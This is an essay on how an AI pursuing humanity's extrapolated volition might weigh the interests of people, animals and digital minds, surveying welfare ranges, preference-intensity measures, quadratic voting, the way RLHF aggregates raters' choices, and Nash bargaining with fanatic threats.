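The incentive to widen a digital mind's welfare range resembles the incentive to copy it. An owner who is not allowed to copy a mind could widen its range instead, and freezing which beings are in the base would not prevent this.

Baum argues that discounting simpler minds would also discount ours beside a superintelligence. Capacity weighting escapes part of this argument because it depends on how much a mind can feel rather than how sophisticated it is. A superintelligence that feels nothing has a welfare range of zero, so it gets no weight. But enhanced humans or digital minds with richer feelings than ours would count for more than we do, and anyone who accepts that a fly should count for less than a person because it can feel less has no obvious reason to object.

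A designer could cap every range at 1. This protects only humans, and it abandons unitarianism, because the same amount of welfare would count for less if it belonged to a being that already had a lot of it. Rethink Priorities considers such a hierarchy of beings very hard to defend. The designer could also flatten the weights, for example by taking the square root of each range, which would give a mind with a range of 10,000 a weight of 100. But this kind of flattening also raises weights below 1, so a black soldier fly's weight would go from 0.013 to 0.11.

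Shulman and Bostrom suggest sharing resources between super-beneficiaries and humans. If humans kept a small fraction of one per cent and super-beneficiaries got the rest, total welfare would be almost as high as if the super-beneficiaries had everything. A spacefaring civilisation would have such vast resources that humans could still live far better than they do now. Sharing is attractive where resources are divisible, but it helps less when the AI must choose between two incompatible futures. It also amounts to a guaranteed minimum for humans, which the capacity weights don't provide.

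### Across the line between brains and software

Fischer and Sebo, in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons* (2024), ask whether we can compare the welfare of humans and AI systems. They conclude that such comparisons are important, because the world may soon contain huge numbers of digital minds, and difficult, because we share less with software than with other animals. They are cautiously optimistic that researchers can make some of these comparisons responsibly.

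The method for animals would fail for language models. It treats traits as evidence of feeling because of what feelings are supposed to do in creatures that evolved to survive. A language model learns from human writing, so it can describe anxiety or refuse a painful option without the evolutionary history that made such behaviour informative in a pig. If a program displayed all 48 behavioural traits and was sentient, the additive model would give it a welfare range of 1. Only the probability of sentience could then lower its weight, and the existing formula estimates that probability by comparing animals with unconscious processes in humans.

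The same model also can't give a mind that feels more than we do a higher score than ours. It assumes that humans have every trait on the list, so no being can have more of them, and a super-beneficiary would also score 1. Adding traits that humans lack would allow higher scores, but someone would first have to say what those traits are and why they make feelings more intense.

Later work has concentrated on the prior question of whether an AI system is conscious. The Digital Consciousness Model, which Fischer's colleagues developed in 2025, combines several theories of consciousness to assess whether particular AI systems might matter morally. An answer would give the probability that a system is sentient, but not the width of its welfare range.

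Browning's problem is also worst here. Engineers often train software with numerical rewards, and in the standard theory, doubling every reward doesn't change the best course of action. If someone doubles the rewards for a sentient program and it behaves exactly as before, either its pleasures and pains are now twice as strong, which would double its weight, or only the numbers have changed. Its behaviour is consistent with both possibilities, and its similarity to other minds is little help in deciding between them.

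## Weight by strength of preference

One being may want a particular result far more than another, even if both have the same welfare range and the same stake in the decision. Under intensity weighting, a wish that is five times as strong counts for five times as much.

Unlike a stake measured in welfare, strength of preference covers people's wish to leave a distant galaxy untouched, and also the neighbours' wish that a woman give up her novels.

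### Strength in Yudkowsky's proposal

In Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, coherence depends on how many people share a wish, how strongly they hold it and how muddled it is, so CEV is not meant to be a majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. In a weighted sum, the smaller group wins if its members' preferences are, on average, more than six times as strong as those of the larger group's members. If the AI halves the weight of the larger group's preference because it is muddled, the threshold falls to three times.

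According to the paper, more intense emotion and a more settled philosophy both make a wish stronger, but one often occurs without the other. For example, a man may be furious about his neighbour's hedge but calm in his lifelong opposition to torture.

Yudkowsky also wanted "no" to count more easily than "yes". He imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. That chance may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. As the AI extrapolates further, it should discount requests for something specific more than it discounts warnings.

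To apply this rule, the AI needs a baseline that separates requests from objections, and the obvious baseline is the world as it is. People who want to abolish ageing are then requesting a change, so their wish counts for less than an equally strong wish to leave human biology alone. A caged hen's wish to get out is discounted for the same reason. The rule is cautious, but it gives extra weight to those who are better off under the present arrangement.

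Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky removes these rules from the starting design and treats them as optional features of a world that people might choose to live in. He worries that if every large change needs broad agreement, people may never get far from the programmers' first version, and they would have to compromise even on how to stop compromising. He would rather let a sufficiently strong win rewrite the whole procedure. This addresses his worry, but it leaves CEV without a settled rule for how much strength of preference counts in its first and most important decision.

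### The intensity problem

Political scientists have argued about this problem for decades. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl asked whether a majority with a slight preference should prevail over a minority that cares passionately about the alternative. Counting heads gives the majority its way however strongly each side feels. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) traces the worry to John Stuart Mill, who feared that majorities would oppress minorities.

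Constitutions already contain partial remedies, including supermajority rules, weighted votes and rights that judges protect. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) argues that all of them work badly, for example by causing gridlock or corruption. A supermajority rule gives a minority that hardly cares the same protection as one that cares deeply.

Rankings that leave out strength of preference can also fail to produce any answer. Baum gives a classic case that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Xavier ranks three options A, B, C. Yusuf ranks them B, C, A, and Zoe ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every option loses to another. Strength of preference can break the cycle. If Xavier and Yusuf only slightly prefer B to C and Zoe strongly prefers C, C may be the best choice. But this works only if the AI can compare the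 strength of Zoe's preference with the strength of Xavier's and Yusuf's.

### Whether anyone can compare strengths

Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that observation can't show whether one person's preference is stronger than another's. We can watch what two people choose, and they can tell us how much they care, but we can't observe their feelings directly to compare them.

Harsanyi thought this was too pessimistic, because people make these comparisons all the time. We imagine being in someone else's position with that person's tastes and upbringing, and we assume that people react alike once we allow for those differences. As in Browning's comparison of animals, this assumption is safest when the minds are similar, and it gives almost no guidance about a digital mind whose designers chose its reactions.

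The philosopher Daniel Hausman raised a different problem in 1995. He argued that if we know only beings' preferences, we can compare how well two beings' preferences are satisfied only by seeing where each stands between its own best and worst outcomes. He thought this comparison was such a poor guide to welfare that we should stop equating welfare with satisfied preferences. For a value-extrapolation procedure, his argument would mean that intensity weighting becomes equal weighting unless the AI measures strength by something besides preferences, most obviously feeling.

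### Feelings as a measure

Arbital discusses a person who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help him is to work out which slice he would enjoy most, judging by emotional intensity "as measured in neurotransmitters". The same page lists less helpful responses, such as giving vegetarians pepperoni because it would taste best to them. A vegetarian's refusal may involve little emotion and still matter more to her than any pleasure she gets from food.

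Measuring feelings therefore misses convictions that people hold calmly, including most of their considered views about the distant future. It also favours hot-tempered people. Two parents may care equally about their child's school, but the one who shouts would get more influence over it.

Measuring neurotransmitters doesn't solve the problem of comparison either, because their levels are as hard to compare between brains as stress hormone levels are between animals, and software has no neurotransmitters.

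The AI must also decide when to measure the strength of a preference. Fred's hatred of Steve is intense now but would fade if Fred became the person he wishes he were. Using the later strength fits the rest of CEV, but nobody knows how strongly a mind would feel about anything after centuries of reflection, or whether reflection would calm every mind equally.

### Range or variance

Normalisation avoids feelings and works from choices alone. If the AI divides a being's utilities by the distance between its best and worst options, it gets the 0-to-1 scale of equal weighting. It could instead divide by their standard deviation, which measures how widely the utilities spread around their average. (The variance is the square of this number, so economists speak of variance normalisation.)

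Both methods erase any overall difference in strength between two beings, so a being that cares deeply about everything is treated the same as one that cares faintly about everything in the same proportions. The methods keep only how much a being cares about one choice compared with its other choices, and even on that they can give different results.

Suppose five friends must choose among ten sites for a festival. Two want the only site in the valley, so they rate it 1 and every other site 0. The other three want to be by the sea, so they rate each of the five coastal sites 1 and the rest 0. Nobody wants the four remaining sites, which are next to a motorway.

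| Method | Two for the valley | Three for the coast | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range, ten sites | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | Coast |
| Variance, ten sites | 2 × 3.33 = 6.7 | 3 × 2 = 6 | Valley |
| Variance, without the motorway sites | 2 × 2.68 = 5.4 | 3 × 2.68 = 8.0 | Coast |

The valley ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, because nine of the ten are the same. The coast ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing by these numbers gives each valley supporter a weight of 1/0.3 = 3.33 and each coast supporter a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, so two valley supporters outweigh three coast supporters.

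Variance normalisation thus favours beings that want something rare. One defence is that somebody who is happy with half the options will often get her way without much influence. It is harder to defend the last row, where removing four sites that nobody wants moves the festival back to the coast. The result therefore depends on how many bad options are on the list. A superintelligence would have to count possible futures before it could apply the rule, and it isn't clear whether two futures that differ by one grain of sand are one option or two.

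Range normalisation picks the coast whether or not the motorway sites are included. Its weakness is that a single extreme option, such as the catastrophe that reversed Ada and Ben's choice, can stretch a being's range by any amount. That option's effect on the standard deviation shrinks as the list of options gets longer.

### A limited budget of votes

We can also measure the strength of a preference by what a being will give up for it. In quadratic voting, each voter gets a stock of credits to spend over many decisions, and v votes on one decision cost v² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, and ten cost 100. Lalley and Weyl show in *Quadratic Voting* (2018) why this price leads people to buy votes in proportion to how much they care about the decision.

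Say that winning is worth U credits to a voter, and that each vote she buys raises her side's chance of winning by p. Buying v votes then brings her, on average,

pUv − v²

She should keep buying until one more vote costs as much as it brings. An extra vote brings pU. Its cost is the slope of v², which is 2v. Setting the two equal gives

v = pU/2

If p is the same for everybody, each voter buys votes in proportion to U. When opponents' votes are counted as negative, the vote total is p/2 times the sum of everyone's U, so the side with more total value wins. For example, if p = 0.1, a voter who values the result at 100 credits buys 5 votes, and four opponents who each value it at 20 credits buy 1 vote each. She wins by 5 to 4, the same ratio as the total values of 100 and 80.

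Only a quadratic price works for every combination of values. If v votes cost v to the power a, each voter buys votes in proportion to U to the power 1/(a − 1), where U is the strength of the voter's preference. This is proportional to U itself only when a = 2.

| Price of v votes | Votes bought by someone who cares five times as much |
|---|---|
| v to the power 1.1 | about 10 million times as many |
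| v to the power 1.5 | 25 times as many |
| v² | 5 times as many |
| v³ | 2.2 times as many |
| v to the power 11 | 1.2 times as many |

As the price approaches a flat rate per vote, the voter with the strongest preference comes to decide the outcome alone. The more steeply the price rises with each extra vote, the closer everyone comes to buying the same number of votes, as in an ordinary election.

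The derivation assumes that voters agree on p, as *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* also stresses, and that they start with a distribution of credits their society considers fair. It also assumes that there are many decisions, each small enough that a saved credit keeps the same value to a voter however many she spends on this one.

Lalley and Weyl (2014) prove in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* that the assumption about p is false in the standard game-theoretic model. When opinion leans one way, most voters buy only a tiny fraction of a vote each, and the total stays near a constant however large the electorate. A voter with an extreme preference on the losing side may then find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. But the chance that an electorate of N people contains such a voter shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so the expected welfare loss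 still shrinks to zero as N grows. The 2018 paper also reports that people in laboratory experiments bought votes roughly in proportion to their values, and that simulations of small electorates rarely lost more than a few per cent of the achievable welfare.

These are good results for referendums. They help much less with CEV, because an AI that knew the strength of every being's preferences on a shared scale could add the strengths up without selling votes. A fixed budget brings in another normalisation, even though it seems to make the shared scale unnecessary. If a voter has a fixed budget and the same p on every decision, she does best by buying votes in proportion to how much she cares about each decision, until the squares of her purchases use up the budget. Doubling the strength of all her preferences doesn't change her purchases, so someone who cares faintly about everything buys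 exactly as many votes as someone who cares intensely in the same proportions. This is the rule that rescaled the heart-transplant lists to the same geometric length. A designer could give more credits to beings with more intense preferences, but only if she already knew who they were.

A single, permanent decision removes the rest of the advantage, because equal budgets then produce a head count, as under Goodin and Tanasoca's rule. Some people have proposed a parliament for CEV in which delegates bargain over limited influence, but these delegates would also need several decisions to trade between.

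Quadratic voting also undermines one remedy for copying, which is to make the copies share the original's budget. Suppose thirty instances of a digital mind share a budget of B credits. Each spends B/30 and buys √(B/30) votes, so together they have √(30B), about 5.5 times as many as the original could buy. This happens because a buyer's first votes take the fewest credits, and every instance gets to buy some. Earlier work by Weyl found quadratic voting fairly robust against some kinds of collusion and fraud. But human conspirators have to find and trust one another, and the owner of a digital mind can avoid that by copying it. The AI would have to charge all thirty instances for their combined votes, so it would have to decide which minds count as one buyer.

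### Values held as absolute

Some people hold values they refuse to trade for anything. In Baum's example, one person believes nobody may ever pollute the environment excessively, and another believes nobody may ever take away people's right to drive as they like. An AI might find both preferences infinitely strong and opposed, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. If only one of them existed, that person's infinite preference would outweigh the finite preferences of all humanity. Letting "no" count more than "yes" does not resolve the conflict, because both values are prohibitions.

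The AI could refuse to recognise infinitely strong preferences, though Baum points out that this distorts the views of people who have them. The choice-based measures all impose such a limit. On a 0-to-1 scale, the environmentalist has to rate every polluted future near 0 and every clean one near 1, which leaves her almost no influence over anything else. With a budget of credits, she spends everything on pollution and her opponent spends everything on driving. Their votes cancel, so the outcome depends on how many people take each side, which is the kind of count that intensity weighting was supposed to improve on.

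Gambles may show that a value is less absolute than its holder says. If the environmentalist would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of excessive pollution to save a city, her preference has a finite strength, even if enormous, and the AI can estimate it. If she would refuse any chance at all, no ordinary utility function describes her preferences, and Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum doesn't apply to her.

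People often state a rule without exceptions because they haven't met a case that would make them want one, so reflection would probably soften many absolute values. If a value remains absolute after reflection, the AI must either treat it as a constraint, which gives its holder a veto, or assign it a numerical weight that she would reject.

### Exaggerated and engineered wants

If the AI asked people how much they cared, everyone would have a reason to claim the strongest possible preference. Quadratic voting discourages this exaggeration by putting a price on votes, and an accurate model of each person's mind would reveal it. Neither method stops people from gaining influence by actually coming to want something more.

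Intensity weighting gives more influence to a political movement that spends years deepening its members' commitment, and less to people who have learned to expect little. A girl whose family has always told her that school is not for girls may want an education only faintly. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. Extrapolation should correct some of them, because people like her would want more if they knew what they were missing, but it has to restore the strength of the wish as well as its direction.

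Strengthening a digital mind's preference could be as easy as copying the mind. The owner who needed twenty copies to get the data centre built would then need none. If everyone else's preference has a strength of 1, the owner only has to raise the mind's preference to 21, and the data centre wins by 61 to 60. The mind resembles a utility monster, except that it only has to want things intensely, whether or not it enjoys them. Freezing the extrapolation base at a date doesn't prevent this. The AI would have to freeze the strengths too, and then it could never take account of a genuine change in how strongly someone wants something.

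CEV contains a test that might help, since it is based on what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. Fred's hatred fails the test because he would rather not have it. A love of data centres that an employer had secretly induced in its staff with drugs would also fail. But a designer who builds a mind from scratch can make it pass by giving it both the want and a sincere approval of the want.

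The AI could instead look into where a want came from, but it would then need to explain why a want designed by a company is disqualified and one instilled by a parent isn't, since parents, churches and advertisers all try to make people want things. Range normalisation would cap the engineered mind at 1, which removes the reward for strengthening its wants but brings back the reward for copying it.

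Weighting by strength also counts malicious preferences. When Yudkowsky argues that a few animal-rights activists could prevail under CEV, he assumes that hardly anyone would get much satisfaction from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide everything else. This is probably true of humans, but it need not be true of minds that somebody builds to be cruel.

### What preference training does now

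Developers already combine many people's preferences when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers and pick the better one. A program learns to score answers in the way that best predicts these picks, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. Each comparison records which answer a person preferred but not how strongly. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that removing a dangerous medical error and polishing a sentence each count as one win.

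Kevin Baum (not the Seth Baum discussed above) and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that training of this kind combines people's moral views whether or not its designers think of it that way, and that choosing how to combine them is a moral decision. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters differ in ways the training data doesn't record, the standard method ranks answers by a known voting rule, the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer.

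This amounts to a hidden normalisation. Each person adds to an answer's score the share of the other answers that she ranks below it, so her first choice counts the same whether she loves it or barely prefers it. The paper's example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 customers each lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20 poorer ones each gain 10. Showing it would add a net 120 units, but the chatbot learns to leave it out because 80 of every 100 comparisons favour the answer without it.

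If people always pick the answer they prefer, no method can reliably recover average utility from these comparisons, even with unlimited data. Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie, because a rater can improve her favourite's chances by marking down its closest rival. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Their own method estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A model trained the standard way on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the prompts designed to trick the chatbot. Ranking answers by the lowest 1% of their estimated scores reduced this to 13%, while accuracy about helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Using the lowest scores is a crude way of giving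 more weight to "no", much as Yudkowsky had wanted.

Real people are inconsistent, and this inconsistency carries some information about strength. Someone who strongly prefers an answer will pick it nearly every time, while someone who is almost indifferent will pick it only slightly more than half the time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, build this into their model. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and she prefers a to b with probability

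1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(a) − u(b))))

The number β sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. They then measure a method's distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

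This is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10.

The proof uses an intense minority. Suppose that β = 5 and that 20% of people value answer a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority almost always pick a, while the majority choose against it only about 62% of the time because they hardly care. So a wins about half of its comparisons with each rival. The rivals also win half of their comparisons with one another, so the data barely distinguish a from the others. Yet a has an average utility of 0.2, against 0.08 for each of the others. With many possible answers, a method that can only guess will almost certainly miss a.

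RLHF does worse than this minimum. For large β, its distortion is at least about β, twice the minimum. Developers usually keep the trained model close to its original version, and under that restriction RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum with or without the restriction. It searches for a random mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons.

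Newer work gets closer to the intensities by using more information about each person. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let a chatbot give different answers to different groups of users, even when the groups overlap. Their method achieves the same minimum for every group at once, and its distortion approaches 1 in groups whose members share a favourite. They tested it with people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method helps when different people can have different outcomes, but not when an AI has to choose one future for everybody.

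Asking the same person the same question several times is more direct. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that the number of repeats needed to rank AI models correctly by average utility grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two models' averages. Halving the gap therefore adds a roughly constant number of repeats, and no method can improve on this rate. Present data fall well short of the repeats needed. One public comparison site had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, fewer than three per user on average.

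Asking the same question repeatedly measures the strength of a preference only if inconsistent answers reflect a weak preference. Whitfill and Slocum doubt this, because people would almost always choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The two preferences look equally strong, though the second matters far more. The models also assume that β is the same for everyone. A digital mind that gave the same answer every time would seem to hold every preference as strongly as the scale allows.

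Whitfill and Slocum ask people directly how strong their preferences are. For more than 25,000 pairs of answers, five people stated how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. This took them only 6 to 10% longer than picking a winner. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the picks alone, so the amounts contained information that the picks lacked. However, nobody had to pay the amount they stated, so they could exaggerate without losing money.

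Money also means less to the rich than to the poor. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for differences between raters by dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of that person's amounts, which is variance normalisation. They can set aside the question of whose preferences count for more because they treat the data as evidence of one developer's preferences. If the five raters were members of an extrapolation base, one who cared ten times as much as the others about every answer would get no more influence than the others.

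## How bargaining rules change the weights

Under every scheme so far, the AI adds up weighted preferences and picks the option with the largest total. It could instead simulate a negotiation among the beings in the extrapolation base and act on the deal they reach. In the parliamentary version of CEV, each person has one delegate, who knows what that person would want after reflection and bargains for it. Delegates can still have unequal influence, because influence also depends on the fallback point, which is what each party expects if they reach no agreement.

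### From moral theories to people

The parliament first appeared in Bostrom's *Moral uncertainty towards a solution* (2009), a blog post about people who don't know which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the probability the person assigns it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Someone who assigns 10% probability to total utilitarianism and 90% to egoism would live mostly for herself but might donate part of her income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would concede nearly everything else in exchange.

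With ordinary voting, the egoist delegates would have no reason to concede anything. So Bostrom has the delegates act as if a lottery will settle the vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. That makes even a small bloc worth bargaining with. No lottery takes place, and the option with the most votes wins, but the delegates don't know this.

Arbital's page on CEV borrowed the parliament in 2016 to settle disagreements between people. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the fullest account of the original idea, a parliament for moral uncertainty. In its example, a hundred imaginary delegates help Kira choose dinner. Forty count only human welfare and want the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. The other sixty think it wrong to order the pie, and ten of those also object strongly to the linguine with clams. Few delegates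 would put the lentil curry first, but nobody strongly objects to it. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win, because each delegate bargains to keep the dish it most objects to out of the lottery that picks the dish.

Delegates gain most when they can trade across several questions. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) imagine Jenny, who gives equal credence to two moral theories and faces two choices. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give a budget either to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. The table gives each outcome's value under the first theory, then under the second.

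| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the delegates bargain over the two choices separately, the sides are evenly matched on each, and the bargaining method that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use decides each choice by a coin toss. The average value is then 0 under both theories. If the delegates bargain over the choices together, each side concedes the choice it cares less about, and the value is 9 under both theories.

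The result therefore depends on how someone divides the agenda. Newberry and Ord admit that separate votes can also produce circular choices, as in Condorcet's example. They say a single vote on everything would avoid this but is far too complicated for a person to work through. That complexity is less of an obstacle for a superintelligence, whose delegates could vote once on the whole future.

### The fallback point as a second weight

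Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the loosely described negotiation with a formula, the weighted version of a bargaining rule by the mathematician John Nash. The AI picks the option x with the largest value of

N(x) = Π (uᵢ(x) − dᵢ)^wᵢ

Here dᵢ is party i's utility at the fallback point, so uᵢ(x) − dᵢ is the party's gain from the deal. The AI raises each gain to the power of the party's weight wᵢ and multiplies the results. Only options that leave nobody below their fallback are eligible. The weights could come from any of the four schemes.

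With this formula, the ranking doesn't depend on the scale of each being's utilities. If Ben's utilities are measured in units half as large, his gain doubles under every option, every product rises by the same factor, and the ranking stays the same. Nobody has to compare Ben's utilities with Ada's. But the ranking now depends on the choice of fallback, as it depended on the choice of scale in a weighted sum.

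Suppose Ada and Ben must divide a field, and each one's utility is the share they get. Ada has weight w and Ben has 1 − w. If Ada gets s, the AI maximises

(s − d_A)^w × (1 − s − d_B)^(1 − w)

Taking logarithms and setting the slope to zero gives w/(s − d_A) = (1 − w)/(1 − s − d_B), so their gains are in the same ratio as their weights. Ada's share is therefore

s = d_A + w(1 − d_A − d_B)

Each gets their fallback, and they split whatever remains in proportion to their weights.

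| | Ada's weight | Ada's fallback | Ben's fallback | Ada's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| More weight for Ada | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Better fallback for Ada | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 70% |
| Worse fallback for Ben | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 70% |

Raising Ada's fallback by 0.4 helps her as much as raising her weight from 0.5 to 0.7. Lowering Ben's fallback by 0.4 has the same effect. His fallback might be lower because he would face a ruinous legal bill if the talks failed. Ada gains nothing directly from that bill, but Ben will give up more land to avoid it.

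A bad enough fallback can overcome any difference in weight. If Ada has a weight of 0.01 but failure to agree would leave Ben at −99, her share is 0.01 × 100 = 1, the whole field. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive a general condition for this. They note that the result is unsurprising in bargaining theory but no less troubling.

Whoever designs an imaginary negotiation has to choose its fallback, the outcome if the parties reach no deal, whereas in a real negotiation the fallback is whatever would actually happen next. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider giving each party the worst outcome available to it, using the result of doing nothing, or picking a random dictator, which means drawing one party by lot, with a chance equal to its weight, and carrying out its favourite option. Bostrom's imaginary lottery has the random-dictator fallback, because a delegate who makes no deal votes for its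 favourite option and expects it to win with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

### How one per cent could claim the whole future

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, shows how a random dictator affects the bargaining when some people want to hurt others. He imagines a few fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. Their belief is sincere, so a perfect model of their minds would not reveal a bluff meant to get a better deal.

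Yudkowsky restates the problem with numbers on Arbital. Suppose the fanatics are 1% of the population, the best future is worth 1 to everyone else, an empty one is worth 0, and the future the fanatics want is worth −100. With a random dictator as the fallback, everyone else expects

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

The majority would therefore accept a guaranteed future worth 0 to them, in which the fanatics use all the resources as they please and leave everyone else alone, to avoid a lottery that will never take place. If they refused to bargain and all voted for their own favourite future, they would win the final count by 99 to 1.

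If the AI could devise a worse punishment, worth −10,000, everyone else would face an expected value of about −99, so they would accept a guaranteed future worth −99. In Cederborg's version, the heretics' delegates vote for a horrific punishment because a clever enough AI could always devise a much worse one.

Giving the fanatics less weight only means that their threat must be worse to work. A group with a share w of the delegates can push everyone else's expectation below 0 if its threat is more than (1 − w)/w times as bad as the best future is good. That ratio is 99 for a group with 1% of the delegates and about a million for a group with one in a million.

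The arithmetic gives the most that everyone else would concede, but they may not have to concede that much. The Nash formula shows the difference if we treat the fanatics and everyone else as two parties. If the fanatics value punishing the heretics exactly as much as owning everything, they get only 2% of the resources. If they value it 50 times as much, they get just over half, because they have to be compensated for giving it up. With a threat of −10,000, they get everything even if they value the punishment no more than owning everything. So the fanatics gain from wanting the punishment more, and also from wanting a worse punishment.

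In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that Cederborg had given more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the fallback. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see this, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that unmodified humans probably shouldn't attempt it anyway. Rejecting that fallback was a large concession, because he had relied on the parliament to show that a small group who cared about animals could protect them.

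Newberry and Ord argued that the parliament resists fanaticism because a theory gets no extra delegates for treating every decision as momentous. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) explains that this reassurance doesn't carry over to people, because some of the billions of people included will want others to suffer. It would be surprising if someone believed in a moral theory that aimed to make another of her theories suffer.

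### Whether there are enough fanatics to matter

A commenter on Cederborg's 2023 post doubts that anyone would still favour eternal torment after reflection, and would exclude anyone who did. The commenter also thinks engineered minds might be capable of about as much happiness as suffering. In that case the threat would be worth −1 instead of −100, and everyone else would expect 0.98 and concede at most 2%.

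These doubts about the extreme case of eternal torment are reasonable, but milder harms can also create the bargaining advantage. Another commenter imagines five people, one of them a sadist, choosing between cake and spanking. If a spanking is four times as bad as cake is good, each of the other four has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 under a random dictator, so they would let the sadist have all the cake.

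Cederborg gives a case closer to politics, in which Todd and Jeff both campaign for animals. Todd wants less suffering, while Jeff wants people to have the right morality and, once he learns that some won't adopt it even after reflection, wants those people punished. In ordinary debate nobody can tell the two apart. In the parliament, a movement's harshest members would have the most bargaining power, because other delegates have to make concessions to get them to drop their demands. Jeff may therefore have more influence than a large number of Todds.

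To exclude fanatics, someone would have to draw a line between Jeff and Todd before the extrapolation. Excluding today's fanatics also would not stop someone from building a cruel digital mind later.

### What other fallback points cost

Giving each party its own worst outcome as a fallback makes matters worse. Everyone else's fallback is then the full −100, with no discount for the small chance that a fanatic becomes dictator. By the formula for the field, the fanatics' share is 0.01 × (1 + 100) = 1.01, so they reach the limit and take everything, even if they value the punishment no more than owning it all. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would ignore any option if another is better for at least one party and worse for none. That stops these options from moving the fallback, but the punishment remains because it is the fanatics' favourite.

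A designer could drop the imaginary lottery and let the delegates vote knowing that the largest bloc wins. The fanatics' 1% would then no longer be a threat, but the majority would regain the absolute power that the lottery was meant to prevent. Cederborg imagines that 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly like the other 49% to suffer as much as possible. Any procedure that always picks an option that would beat every other in a two-way vote would grant this wish, however weak it was. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war would deter a majority that hardly cared, but having a superintelligence carry out the result would remove that risk.

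The fallback could also be the world without the AI. If that world is worth 0.1 to everyone else and 0 to the fanatics, the fanatics get 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9% of the resources. This is by far the best result so far, because a threat has no effect when the fallback doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

But it builds present advantages into the deal. Suppose caged hens start at −0.5 and their owners at 0.8, and a better arrangement would create 0.7 to share. With equal weights, each side gains 0.35, so the owners rise to 1.15 and the hens to −0.15, which is still a life worse than nothing. Carol, the rich woman who wanted weight to follow current influence, would get much of what she asked for without any extra weight.

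A fallback of this kind also gives everyone a veto, because an option is eligible only if it leaves nobody below their fallback. Cederborg argues that in a large population every possible action, including inaction, makes things worse for someone. Even two people may be enough, if each can't bear to live in a world where an AI leaves heretics unpunished and each considers the other's friends heretics. Whatever the AI does, at least one of them would rather it had never existed. The other two fallbacks avoid this deadlock. A random dictator is itself a lottery over the available options, so choosing that lottery leaves nobody worse off. When the fallback is each person's worst available option, no option can leave anyone below it.

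### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg's own fix keeps the fallback unchanged but restricts which preferences the AI may consider. A preference about Steve counts only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of the AI taking it into account. The same rule protects everyone else in the base.

A fanatic drawn as dictator could then take all the resources but couldn't order the punishment. Everyone else would expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, so they would concede at most 1%, which is the fanatics' share of the population. The rule also stops a narrow majority from tormenting a minority, which changing the fallback point can't do without other drawbacks.

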